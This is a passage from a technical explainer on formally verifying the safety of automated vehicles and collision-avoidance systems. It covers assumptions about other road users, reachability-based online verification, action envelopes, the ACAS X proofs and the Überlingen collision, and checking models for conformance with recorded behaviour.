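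*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers follow the RSS rules exactly at all times, and the same is true of the highway code. The law can also be too permissive. A driver may legally brake as hard as possible when a child runs into the road, so legality alone puts no useful limit on the lead car's braking.

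Some regulations directly set a limit on what other vehicles are assumed to do. A German rule for automated vehicles, quoted in the IEEE slides, lets designers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the worked example, this increases the gap from 22.0 to 27.0 metres. The slides also cite a UN regulation on automated lane keeping that classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but that figure concerns the automated car's own braking. In January 2022 the IEEE working group knew of no other such assumptions in regulation.

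### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour and IEEE 2846

The working group was then finishing a standard for assumptions of this kind. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the slides define as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This bound differs from the legal one. The standard's scenarios include a pedestrian who crosses against a red signal and a driver who ignores one, because these things happen even though they are illegal. Full emergency braking on an empty road for no reason may be legal in some places, but an experienced driver wouldn't plan for it.

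IEEE published the standard, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022 and has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025. According to a May 2026 status report (IEEE, 2026), the amendment adds scenarios and road users. The approved draft was then on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, had votes in the group at the time, so firms that build automated vehicles, or supply those that do, largely define foreseeable behaviour.

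The standard gives a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider. The group derived it by describing a common situation, listing the quantities that govern each road user's motion, selecting those it judged relevant to safety, and stating an assumption about each. The slides on the draft cover seven situations, including following another road user, meeting a pedestrian crossing the road, and entering an intersection where a parked bus blocks the view.

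For car following, the assumption is an upper limit on how hard the lead vehicle brakes. When another car follows behind, the assumptions also cover the most its driver may accelerate, the longest he may take to respond and the least he will brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the assumptions include his speed, how quickly he can turn and how long he takes to respond.

The slides give each limit as a symbol and leave its value open. One company could use 10 m/s² for the lead car and another 7 m/s², and both would have considered the assumption. This is reasonable in a standard that has to serve different countries and operating domains, but compliance alone doesn't determine the following distance, and no one can observe a violation until the company has chosen a number. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, offers guidance on finding and checking values.

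According to IEEE's web page for the working group, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. The selected situations are also not exhaustive, according to the slides. The standard is quite useful for checking that a designer hasn't forgotten to bound some quantity, but the designer still has to find the bound.

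RSS also leaves its parameter values open. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want developers and regulators to settle them together, preferably early. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, the documentation for a software library that implements RSS, describes its values as suggestions open for discussion.

### Limits taken from data

The remaining option is to measure what drivers do and set the limit by how rarely they exceed it. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) does this for lead cars that slow down, using 63 hours of driving data with 20.6 such events per hour, or about 1,300 in all. An event counts as reasonably foreseeable if events at least that severe happen more often than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of once in ten hours, the limit on average deceleration is 2.34 m/s².

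The 2.34 m/s² bound is set so that real drivers exceed it about once in ten hours of driving, or in roughly one braking event out of 200. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would meet about 1,000 such events every day, and a proof that assumes this bound would cover none of them.

A stricter threshold needs more data. If events exceed the limit only once in a hundred hours, 63 hours of driving should contain fewer than one such event, so the limit depends on the curve that the researchers fit to the milder events. For the same reason, a sample of this size provides little evidence of how often a lead driver brakes harder than 8 m/s², the rate that someone relying on the 22-metre gap would want to know.

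The figure is also an average over the whole manoeuvre, whereas the RSS limit applies at every instant. A driver who averages 2 m/s² may brake much harder for a moment. Published values differ partly because they measure different things. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) lists 2.01 m/s² as a reasonably foreseeable value, 3.0 m/s² from ordinary driving on an inner-city ring road, and 6.0 and 6.5 m/s² for maximum or emergency braking. Using the 2.01 m/s² value in a formula that requires maximum or emergency braking would be a mistake.

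Applied to the worked example, the different bounds give the following gaps, with both cars at 20 m/s and the automated car unchanged:

| Limit on the lead car's braking | Where the limit comes from | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (it may stop dead) | Worst physical case | 47.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | German rule | 27.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | Example value for RSS | 22.0 m |
| 6.5 m/s² | Published value for emergency braking | 16.2 m |
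| 2.34 m/s² | Average that drivers exceed once in ten hours | 1.2 m |

The last row needed a separate calculation because a lead car that brakes at 2.34 m/s² brakes less hard than the follower can. This breaks the condition $b_{\text{own}} < b_{\text{lead}}$, and the RSS formula would have returned a gap of zero. The correct gap of 1.2 metres is still clearly too short for driving at 72 km/h, and the 2023 study doesn't propose driving that close. Its purpose is to decide which collisions a system should be expected to prevent, and a threshold that suits that purpose can be much too lenient for a proof.

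For the lead car, the physical braking limit is probably the best of the four, because going from 8 to 10 m/s² requires only five more metres and removes most of the dispute about drivers' habits. For oncoming cars and people on pavements, physical limits leave the automated car nowhere safe to go. The designer has to rely on law or foreseeability there, and should record that other people can break those bounds at any time.

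### Computing the set afresh in each situation

RSS still requires someone to write a separate rule for each kind of situation. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) note that every traffic situation is unique, so they have the car verify its plans while it drives. The car computes everywhere the road users it currently detects could go under the assumed limits, and accepts a plan only if it avoids all those places.

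The first step is the reachable set. Pek and colleagues write $\mathcal{X}_0$ for the possible present states of another road user, including measurement error, and $\mathcal{U}$ for the accelerations and other inputs he may choose. If $\chi(r; x_0, u)$ is the state he reaches at time $r$ from the state $x_0$ with the inputs $u$, then

$$\mathcal{R}(r) = \{\, \chi(r; x_0, u) \;:\; x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\; u(t) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } t \in [0, r] \,\}$$

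For instance, suppose a car is travelling at exactly 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². After one second it is between 16 and 24 metres further along the lane. This interval covers every case, whether the car brakes throughout, accelerates throughout or switches between the two several times.

A collision depends on the ground a vehicle covers, so the software converts each reachable set into an *occupancy set* $\mathcal{O}(t)$, which contains every point that some part of the vehicle could occupy at time $t$. It does the same for the automated car along its planned path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering. If $\mathcal{O}_{\text{own}}$ is the automated car's occupancy set and $\mathcal{O}_{\text{others}}$ combines those of everyone else, the plan is free of collisions up to the time $t_h$ if

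$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{own}}(t) \cap \mathcal{O}_{\text{others}}(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, t_h]$$

The theorem guarantees that no collision can occur within the assumed limits if the sets never overlap. An overlap does not mean that a collision will occur, because two drivers would still have to choose the same spot at the same time.

This asymmetry lets the researchers simplify their models of other road users. *The accident preventers*, a Technical University of Munich article on the group's work, explains that the modelled road users can move more freely than real ones. For example, a model car that could slide sideways would reach every position a real car can reach and some others. The simplification makes the computation faster, and its only drawback is that the software sometimes rejects a safe plan.

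The input set $\mathcal{U}$ and the permitted lanes are where the bounds come back in. Pek and colleagues use four assumptions about vehicles:

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Acceleration and braking stay below a maximum | Stopping dead, or shooting forward |
| Nobody drives backwards in a lane | Reversing towards the car behind |
| Nobody accelerates further above a set speed | Heavy speeding |
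| Lane changes lead only into lanes with the same direction of travel | Swerving into oncoming traffic |

The first row is a physical limit and the others are mostly traffic law. Each one shrinks the occupancy set. If the car in the example stops accelerating at 22 m/s, it can get at most 21.75 metres ahead in one second instead of 24.

When a driver breaks an assumption, the software stops applying it to him, and the set of positions he might reach grows again. If his car is already travelling at 23 m/s, above the limit of 22 m/s, the software allows for positions up to 27 metres ahead. It still assumes that he won't swerve into oncoming traffic and that all the other drivers respect the speed limit.

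This method is sensible for a driver who has already shown how he drives, but it can't help at the first instant of a violation. Until a car crosses the centre line, the software has verified its current plan only for the case where the car doesn't cross. Once the car has crossed, the new set of behaviours is accurate, but there may be no safe plan left. The method works best for violations that give some warning, such as speeding, and worst for a sudden swerve.

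### A fail-safe trajectory in reserve

Occupancy sets grow as the prediction extends further ahead, and after several seconds they can cover the whole road. A car that needed a verified plan for its full journey could therefore never set off. Pek and colleagues solve this by verifying only the first part of the intended plan together with an emergency manoeuvre, the *fail-safe trajectory*, that follows it and brings the car to a safe state.

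The car follows the intended plan while its software looks for the next verified combination of plan and emergency manoeuvre. If the software finds one, the car carries on; otherwise it executes the emergency manoeuvre it already has. That manoeuvre is still valid because the earlier check covered everything the other road users were allowed to do in the meantime. So a car that starts with a verified combination always has a safe manoeuvre to fall back on, as long as the assumptions hold. Pek and colleagues store the manoeuvre in redundant memory so that it survives a failure of the planning computer.

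The emergency manoeuvre must also leave the car somewhere safe, because a car that stops in the middle of a junction could still be hit. Pek and Althoff therefore require the manoeuvre to end in an "invariably safe" state, from which the car can remain free of collisions indefinitely, such as a standstill in a place where stopping is allowed. They also compute the last moment at which a safe way out still exists, and let the manoeuvre branch off from the intended plan at that moment, so that the software interferes as late as possible.

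*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee *legal safety*, meaning that the automated car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff object to RSS because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Legal safety has much the same weakness until the software notices a violation. Unlike RSS, it can then correct the assumption for that road user alone, and its check doesn't require a rule written for the situation. Pek and Althoff's other objection, that RSS has no formal specification, is weaker now that Strauss and Mitsch have supplied one for travel along a lane.

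### How the researchers tested it

Althoff and Dolan drove an automated vehicle with their method at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and colleagues tested the version with fail-safe trajectories on two simulated cases. In the first, a car suddenly moves into the automated car's lane on a highway, and the fail-safe trajectory takes the automated car onto the hard shoulder. In the second, which BMW had recorded in a city, a pedestrian crosses against a red light in front of a car travelling at 13.8 m/s. The automated car avoided a collision in both. The whole computation took 16 milliseconds in the first case and 14 in the second on a 1.4 GHz processor, fast enough for a car that replans 20 times a second.

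In the city case, Pek and colleagues limit a pedestrian's acceleration to 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone standing on the kerb needs 2.3 seconds to reach a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, which many people could reach in about one second. The low limit made little difference in the test because the pedestrian was already walking, but it would leave out a child who dashes from between parked cars.

Pek and Althoff later tested the method on a BMW 7-series, feeding the car random steering and acceleration commands. They also examined how often the software intervened in recorded city traffic, and concluded that it didn't make the car overly cautious. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues used critical urban situations from real traffic, and even paired the software with a planner that ignored other road users. The car still executed only safe trajectories. This is a good test of the central claim, because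 such a planner will propose trajectories that hit people, and only the verification prevents the car from executing them.

TUM, which developed the software, reports that the data came from test drives in Munich, that the software looked three to six seconds ahead, and that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance. A recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted if the automated car had braked where the original car did not. None of these tests measured how often ordinary drivers break the four assumptions, so they support the claim that the car is safe within the limits but don't establish how much of real traffic the limits cover.

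### The bounds that remain

With online verification, designers don't have to list situations in advance, whether that means working through $10^{82}$ combinations of cars and lanes or predicting that a cyclist, a bus and a roadworks barrier will meet at the same corner. They can also replace the planner, even with a machine-learning system that nobody can verify, because the car checks each plan before executing it. Pek and colleagues expect this to avoid much of the testing that follows a software change, since only the safety layer would need certification, and their prototypes of its modules contain a few thousand lines of code.

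The designer still has to bound each kind of actor before the car sets off. If the lead car can brake harder than the assumed limit of 8 m/s², the software will keep approving plans that follow it slightly too closely, on every road and in every planning cycle. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. An undetected cyclist has no occupancy set, so the overlap check can't reject a plan that would hit the cyclist.

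The software also has to identify the type of each object it detects. Pek and colleagues take the motion limits from a database with models for cars, lorries, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. A mattress that falls off a roof rack fits none of these models. The designer can add a model for falling loads, with bounds on how far they bounce and slide, but only if he anticipates them.

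## Modelling the actors the designer controls

A model needs to include a range of behaviours for a car even when the designer writes its software. The software picks one action in each situation, but the car never carries out its commands exactly. Suppose the software orders braking at 6 m/s² from a speed of 20 m/s. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and deliver exactly 6 m/s², the car stops after 37.3 metres. If the delay can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and the braking anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5 m/s², the stopping distance can be anywhere from 32.8 to 42.4 metres. A proof that uses only 37.3 metres doesn't cover the cases where the car takes longer to stop.

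Sensor noise widens the set further, because the car may start braking earlier or later than it would with exact readings. The software may also differ from the model, for instance if a programmer changes it after the model is finished.

*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) treats such deviations as an opponent's moves in a game. In its driving examples, the opponent can disturb both the timing of the controller's decisions and the vehicle's motion, and the vehicle has to stay safe regardless. The opponent's power is limited, because no car could be guaranteed to stay safe if its brakes might never respond. So the designer has to assume limits on how his own car behaves, much as he does for other drivers, although he can at least measure his car's brakes.

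*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, represents each action as a pair $(d, M)$, where $d$ is its duration and $M$ is a set of bounds on quantities such as acceleration and speed. The action "accelerate to 20 m/s" then covers every acceleration within a range, until the speed is close enough to 20 m/s. A plan is a sequence of actions, and each action starts from all the states in which the previous one could have ended, so the uncertainty usually grows along the plan. To model a delay, the paper adds an action that covers everything the actor might do before it responds.

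### Extracting the model from the code

A designer can keep the model close to the software by generating it from the source code. König, Heinzemann and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, did this in 2024 for a highway planner that Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing. The planner decides when to accelerate, brake or change lane. The researchers' tool translated more than 1,000 lines of C++ code for moving to a faster lane into the input language of a model checker. When the developers changed the code, the tool could generate a new model automatically.

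The environment model has three straight lanes. Every second, each of the other cars picks a new acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s², and it may begin a lane change or abandon one halfway. The model checker then looked for any sequence of choices in which the automated car hits a car in front of it. It found two faults:

- The planner kept track of only the nearest car ahead in each lane. If that car pulled out of the lane and sped up while the next one braked hard, the planner accelerated into the second car.
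- The planner looked only one lane to the side. It chose the empty middle lane and waited two seconds before moving over, by which time a car from the far lane had moved into the same space.

König and colleagues replayed both collisions with the full driving software and confirmed them. They think ordinary testing would also have found these faults, but with considerably more effort.

The method is more convincing when it finds a collision than when it finds none. The model assumes perfect sensors and exact execution of every command, and its time advances in one-second steps. The automated car therefore has no delay or tracking error beyond what the code contains. After the researchers corrected both faults in a simplified planner of about 100 lines, the model checker proved that the planner causes no such collision, but they consider it unclear what the proof means for a real car. Extracting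 the model from the code makes the two match more closely, but the designer still has to add the ranges for brakes and sensors.

It also takes a lot of computing time. A complete check took between one and seven hours with two other cars, and 5.7 days with four. A search limited to a fixed number of steps handled ten cars in about 20 minutes, but this kind of search can only find faults and can't prove there are none. The researchers don't think the method is feasible today for planners that use neural networks.

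### Proving an envelope of safe actions

Alternatively, the designer can leave the controller's code out of the proof. The designer instead proves which actions are safe in each state, a set called the *action envelope*, and adds a small program that replaces any action outside it. Kouskoulas and colleagues model the main controller as able to take any action in its repertoire until the next decision, so it could be a neural network or an unpredictable human operator.

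Let $T$ be the time between decisions and $s$ the present state. Let $h$ stand for commands that the system has issued but not yet carried out, and $r$ for the transition to a new plan $\sigma$. The proof supplies a condition $\Psi$ that is true only if the sequence of actions is safe for all future time. With $+\!\!+$ for joining sequences, a state is *safeable* if

$$\exists \sigma:\; \Psi\big(s,\; h +\!\!+ (T, M_{\text{free}}) +\!\!+ r +\!\!+ \sigma\big)$$

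Here $M_{\text{free}}$ covers the controller's whole repertoire. In a safeable state the controller can do as it likes for a time $T$, and a safe plan will still exist afterwards. A state is *critical* if this condition fails but some plan is still safe when the system starts it at once:

$$\exists \sigma:\; \Psi\big(s,\; h +\!\!+ r +\!\!+ \sigma\big)$$

If no plan meets either condition, Kouskoulas and colleagues call the state unsafe.

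The earlier car-following example has the same structure if its half-second response time becomes the interval between decisions and the brakes respond at once. The state is safeable when the gap is more than 22.0 metres, the RSS minimum. Between 8.3 and 22.0 metres it is critical, and the following car has to brake now. Below 8.3 metres no plan guarantees safety, although the cars won't collide if the lead driver never brakes.

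As with online verification, the designer can replace the main controller without a new proof, provided the new controller takes only actions that the model includes. But the envelope still depends on the car's real brakes. If they deliver only 5 m/s² where the proof assumes 6, the program will step in too late.

### Replacing a learned component with a contract

An envelope also requires the positions of the lane and the other cars, which often come from a neural network. Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, calculates that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about $10^{362{,}000}$ possible values. The number of possible images is one obstacle, and another is that nobody can define mathematically which of them show a lane.

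Hsieh solves this by treating the camera and the network as a single component. It outputs a few numbers, such as the car's heading and its distance from the middle of the lane, which can be compared with their true values. The designer assumes a bound on the error and proves that the car stays safe for every output whose error is within the bound. Tests then estimate how often the real component's error stays within it. Hsieh applied this to a lane-keeping vehicle, a farm robot that follows rows of corn, and a formation of drones.

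The assumed bound can serve as the guarantee $\mathcal{G}$ of a contract in ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues released in November 2025. For the camera, $\mathcal{G}$ might be "the error is at most 1 metre" and the assumption $\mathcal{A}$ "daylight and no rain". A behaviour satisfies the contract if $\mathcal{A} \Rightarrow \mathcal{G}$ holds for it, so any behaviour with rain satisfies the contract, however large the camera's error.

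Each piece of evidence for a contract yields a lower bound $p$ on the probability that the contract holds, with a confidence $c$. For two contracts that both have to hold, the combined bound is

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1 \quad \text{with confidence } c_1 c_2$$

If the bounds for two components are 99 and 97 per cent, the bound for the system is about 96 per cent. Ten components at 99 per cent each give a bound of only about 90 per cent, so a long chain of moderately reliable components gives a weak guarantee. The product $c_1c_2$ also assumes that the designer gathered the two pieces of evidence independently.

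In the emergency-braking example, the sensor proof covers the conditions in 35 per cent of the generated cases. The tool counts those cases as passed without simulating them and uses the whole test budget on the rest. After eight hours, it had shown that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases. Testing the whole system for eight hours gave a lower bound of 91.55 per cent at the same confidence, which the combined method exceeded after only 15 minutes.

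A later case study involves a drone flying along a wall in wind. The proof covers 53 per cent of cases, and the bound rises from 99.61 to 99.81 per cent, which halves the share of flights that might fail. The researchers spent a long time writing the braking system's proofs by hand in the theorem prover Lean. For the drone, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the proofs took a few minutes. Lean rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it can't detect that a manufacturer's error bound is wrong.

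These percentages are good evidence that the method reduces the number of tests needed, but they don't show much about any actual camera. The "camera" in the braking study returns the true distance plus a small random error and uses no neural network. The bounds also apply only to simulated drives, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

### Several controlled actors

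A company that runs a fleet controls several actors at once. Hsieh studied a delivery system in which ground vehicles and quadrotors coordinate by radio. He proved that the coordination software prevents collisions if every vehicle moves within stated limits, then checked those limits separately for each type of vehicle. For example, if two quadrotors follow plans that are always at least 5 metres apart, and each stays within 2 metres of its plan, their centres stay at least 1 metre apart.

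That argument fails when one drone stops following commands. A drone that loses its link and flies off at up to 10 m/s could be anywhere within 10 metres after a second, so the 2-metre limit no longer applies. The designer can let any drone in the model become an uncontrolled actor at any time, or list "every drone remains under control" as an assumption. The second option makes the proof much easier but excludes the situation in which people would most want a guarantee.

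### Pilots in the ACAS X proofs

The designer of an aircraft collision avoidance system controls the advisories it gives, but the pilots fly the manoeuvres themselves. ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS issue advisories such as "climb" or "descend" when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. ACAS X aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

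Kouskoulas and colleagues model an encounter with four actors, which are the vertical and horizontal motions of each aircraft. Only the vertical motion of the pilot's own aircraft counts as controlled, because the advisories don't affect the rest. The model still allows a wide range of vertical motion. The pilot may take up to 5 seconds to respond to a first advisory and up to 3 seconds for later ones, and may manoeuvre freely in the meantime. After that the pilot accelerates at no less than a quarter of gravity, or a third for a strengthened advisory, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed.

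When the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, a pilot who flies level for the full 5 seconds and then complies as gently as the model allows takes 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. Without the delay, the same climb would take 5.6 seconds, so a proof that ignored the delay would put 100 feet of separation 5 seconds too early.

Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lets the intruder change its vertical speed in some models and its horizontal direction in another. The two pilots decide independently, and the pilot who receives the advisory can't know the intruder's next move. The intruder's acceleration still needs a limit, because no strategy works against an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre one's own in every respect.

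Their theorem shows that the pilot always has *some* manoeuvre that prevents a collision. This is weaker than showing that *every* manoeuvre that complies with the advisory prevents one.

None of these proofs covers the ACAS X software itself. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, the software's central table defines more than 29 million regions and would produce at least half a trillion cases to check. Researchers instead prove which advisories are safe in which states and compare the software's advice with the result. In one such comparison, researchers found states in which the May 2016 version of ACAS X gave advice that could lead to a collision if the pilot followed it, although safe advice existed.

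Kouskoulas and colleagues simulated encounters that pass through those states. When the sensors behaved as the proofs assumed, their envelope prevented every near-collision. They then added noise from the real tracking software, which their model had left out. ACAS X alone had near-collisions in around 90 per cent of these deliberately dangerous encounters, and adding the envelope reduced this to around 45 per cent. That reduction is useful but still far from the proven rate of zero, and the whole difference comes from noise in the controlled aircraft's own equipment.

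### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154M, both equipped with TCAS, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes the sequence. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. TCAS then advised them to climb, but they kept descending. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend, and they did.

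The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The cockpit remarks in an appendix to the BFU report include "It says 'climb'" and "He is guiding us down". Learmount, who covered the report for FlightGlobal, writes that the crew also ignored a second advisory, to increase their climb.

TCAS could choose the advisories but could not make crews follow them. The Tupolev's crew was therefore an uncontrolled actor by the test of whether the designer can enforce the rule, and a model in which both crews obey excludes this collision. The assumption of obedience was also weaker than it may have looked, because the BFU lists incomplete and partly contradictory rules on such systems as a systemic cause.

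Even the Boeing's crew, who followed their advisory, flew outside the pilot model that researchers later used for ACAS X. Although they reacted within about 2 seconds and the model allows 5, the flight recorder shows that their vertical acceleration changed by only about a tenth of gravity, where the model requires a quarter. They reached 1,500 feet per minute about 14 seconds after the advisory, while a pilot in the model who flies level for the full 5 seconds gets there in 8.1. The BFU doesn't list this slower response among the causes, but the difference suggests that a designer should check the assumed response against recorded flights even for crews who follow advisories.

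If the proof treats the other aircraft as an intruder that may climb or descend within a limit, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, the scenario set can include a descending Tupolev. But the guarantee then applies only when the encounter begins in a state from which one's own aircraft can still escape the intruder's worst move.

### When other actors respond

The Boeing and the Tupolev were each part of the other's surroundings, and the same is true of cars. Other drivers' behaviour depends on what the automated car does, so limits derived from traffic around one controller may not hold around another.

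Suppose a company records traffic around a test car that keeps a gap of 40 metres. Other drivers sometimes move into the middle of the gap. A 5-metre car there leaves 17.5 metres in front of the test car, so the company assumes that cut-ins leave at least 15 metres. It then releases a controller that keeps a gap of 25 metres. The same car in the middle of this gap leaves 10 metres, so the assumption fails even though nobody is driving more aggressively than before.

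A model avoids this problem if it limits what drivers can do from each state instead of replaying recorded driving. König and colleagues let the other cars do almost anything, provided the automated car could still avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once at up to 8 m/s². The model checker explores the other cars' possible responses to whatever the planner does.

Their rule has the drawback of excluding any driver who cuts in so closely that even immediate braking would not prevent a collision. It also ties the other drivers' behaviour to the automated car's brakes. A designer who lowers the braking figure to 6 m/s² for a heavier vehicle in effect assumes that other drivers will leave more room when they cut in, so a vehicle with worse brakes gets an easier test.

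### Circular assumptions

Interaction causes a logical problem when two contracts depend on each other. Suppose automated cars A and B, from different manufacturers, drive side by side in adjacent lanes. The first manufacturer guarantees that A keeps its lane as long as B does, and the second guarantees that B keeps its lane as long as A does. Write $a_n$ for "A keeps its lane at step $n$" and $b_n$ for the same statement about B:

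$$b_n \Rightarrow a_n \qquad\qquad a_n \Rightarrow b_n$$

Together the contracts establish only that the cars either both keep their lanes or both leave them, so they don't rule out a collision. If both cars leave their lanes at step 5 and collide, each contract's assumption is false at that step, so neither car has broken its contract.

Time can break the circle. Each manufacturer guarantees the next step on the basis of what the other car has done so far, and both cars start in their lanes:

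$$a_0 \wedge b_0, \qquad (b_0 \wedge \dots \wedge b_n) \Rightarrow a_{n+1}, \qquad (a_0 \wedge \dots \wedge a_n) \Rightarrow b_{n+1}$$

The conclusion follows by induction. If both cars have stayed in their lanes up to step $n$, both contracts apply, so both cars stay in their lanes at step $n+1$.

The new contracts require more of each manufacturer, which has to show that its car keeps its lane for one more step even if the other car swerves during that step. This is a natural way to state the guarantee for a real car, which can only react to what the other car has already done because its sensors and software take time. The proof also has to cover the motion between steps.

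The reasoning also stops being circular if one car's guarantee doesn't depend on the other car. If A keeps its lane whatever B does, then B's assumption is true and B keeps its lane too. A might still leave its lane for a reason unrelated to B, such as a burst tyre. B's contract then guarantees nothing from the next step on, and B's designer needs a bound on where a car with a burst tyre can go.

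## Checking the set against recorded behaviour

In the braking example, the model allows any deceleration between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s² when the software orders 6. An engineer can check this range by ordering the same braking in a real car and comparing the measured speeds with those the model allows. A model is *conformant* if, in a stated sense, it allows everything the real system can do. Certain safety properties proved for the model then hold for the real system too. But recordings only show some of the system's past behaviour, so the engineer also needs to know how likely the next run is to stay within the model.

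### Three forms of conformance

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three forms of conformance, each stricter than the last. Each compares the real system $S_{\rm T}$ with the model $S_{\rm M}$ in the same test case $m$, consisting of a starting state and a planned sequence of commands. Wind, wear or sensor noise can change the outcome each time the same test case is run.

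The weakest form is *reachset conformance*. Let $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S)$ be the set of all outputs, such as speed and position, that a system $S$ can produce at time step $k$. The model is reachset-conformant if

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_{\rm T}) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_{\rm M}) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } m$$

If the model can't reach a forbidden output at some step, the real system can't either. This is enough for the overlap check in online verification, which compares the positions of road users one moment at a time.

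*Trace conformance* compares whole runs. With $\mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S)$ for the set of all output sequences that $S$ can produce, it requires

$$\mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S_{\rm T}) \subseteq \mathcal{T}_y^{(m)}(S_{\rm M}) \quad \text{for all } m$$

A simple braking model shows the difference. In the model, the car brakes at a constant rate throughout a stop, between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s². Starting from 20 m/s, its speed is between 13.5 and 14.5 m/s after one second and between 7 and 9 m/s after two. Suppose the real brakes deliver 6.5 m/s² for the first second and then fade to 5.5. The real car's speed is then 13.5 m/s after one second and 8 m/s after two. Both speeds are within the model's ranges, so this run is consistent with reachset conformance. But no single run of the model contains both speeds, because a model car that has slowed to 13.5 m/s after one second must be at 7 m/s after two.

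A proof that the brakes never fade during a stop would therefore hold for the model but not for the car. Trace conformance rules out such a model, so properties about the order and timing of outputs, such as "whenever the warning light comes on, the car stops within five seconds", also hold for the car if they are proved for the model.

The strictest form, *simulation conformance*, requires the model to reproduce the system's internal states and outputs together for every real run. Without it, a model might produce all the right speeds but the wrong brake pressures, and a proof that the pressure never bursts a hose wouldn't apply to the real system. With simulation conformance the proof would apply, but the engineer has to measure the pressure to check that the model conforms.

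The inclusion argument requires the observed behaviour $b^{*}$ to be in the scenario set $M$. For outputs, this requirement is trace conformance. The run with fading brakes is not in $M$, but a collision proof that uses only the range of positions at each moment still covers it, as long as the run's positions stay within those ranges. The designer therefore has to know which kind of property the proof establishes before choosing the test.

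### Fitting the uncertainty to recordings

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, use recordings to fit the model's uncertainty as well as to check it. In practice the work has five steps:

1. Put the real system through a range of test cases and record the commands and outputs.
2. Compute the model's reachable sets for the same starting states and commands.
3. Find the measured points that lie outside these sets.
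4. Widen the uncertain quantities until every point is inside, choosing the widths that enlarge the reachable sets least.
5. Repeat the check on recordings that played no part in the fit.

A computer can do the third and fourth steps together by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the cost and all the constraints are linear. Let $\alpha$ list the widths to be found, such as how far the braking may differ from its nominal value in either direction. For recording $m$, let $r^{(m)}$ be the difference between the recorded and the predicted outputs, $\beta^{(m)}$ the deviations that would explain it, and $H^{(m)}$ a matrix that converts deviations into changes in output. In simplified form, the problem is

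$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \gamma^{\top}\alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad r^{(m)} = H^{(m)}\beta^{(m)}, \;\; |\beta^{(m)}| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every recording } m$$

The weights $\gamma$ measure how much each width enlarges the reachable sets.

Suppose the model predicts speeds of 14 m/s after one second of braking and 8 m/s after two, and the recording shows 14.3 and 8.6. Braking at 5.7 m/s² instead of 6 would explain both readings, and so would a speedometer error of up to 0.6 m/s. Allowing for the weaker brakes widens the range of predicted speeds by 0.3 m/s in each direction after one second and by 0.6 after two. Allowing for the speedometer error widens it by 0.6 m/s in each direction both times. The program attributes the difference to the brakes because that widens the range less.

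The program picks the explanation with the lowest penalty, which may not be the true one. If the recording had stopped after one second, the penalty for a speedometer error of 0.3 m/s would have been no higher than the penalty for weaker brakes. A model with that error and perfect brakes would allow at most 8.3 m/s after two seconds, which excludes the actual speed of 8.6 m/s. Recordings should therefore last at least as long as the predictions the proof relies on.

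The engineer's choice of which quantities can vary also matters. Lützow and Althoff compared several methods on simulated systems whose true uncertainty they knew. When they placed the uncertainty where it acted in the system, the fitted reachable sets were on average as large as the true ones. A method that allowed only measurement errors produced sets 1.88 times as large by their measure, and some of its models still failed to cover new data. When the methods had no knowledge of the system's equations, the best one produced sets about 6.5 times as large as the true ones.

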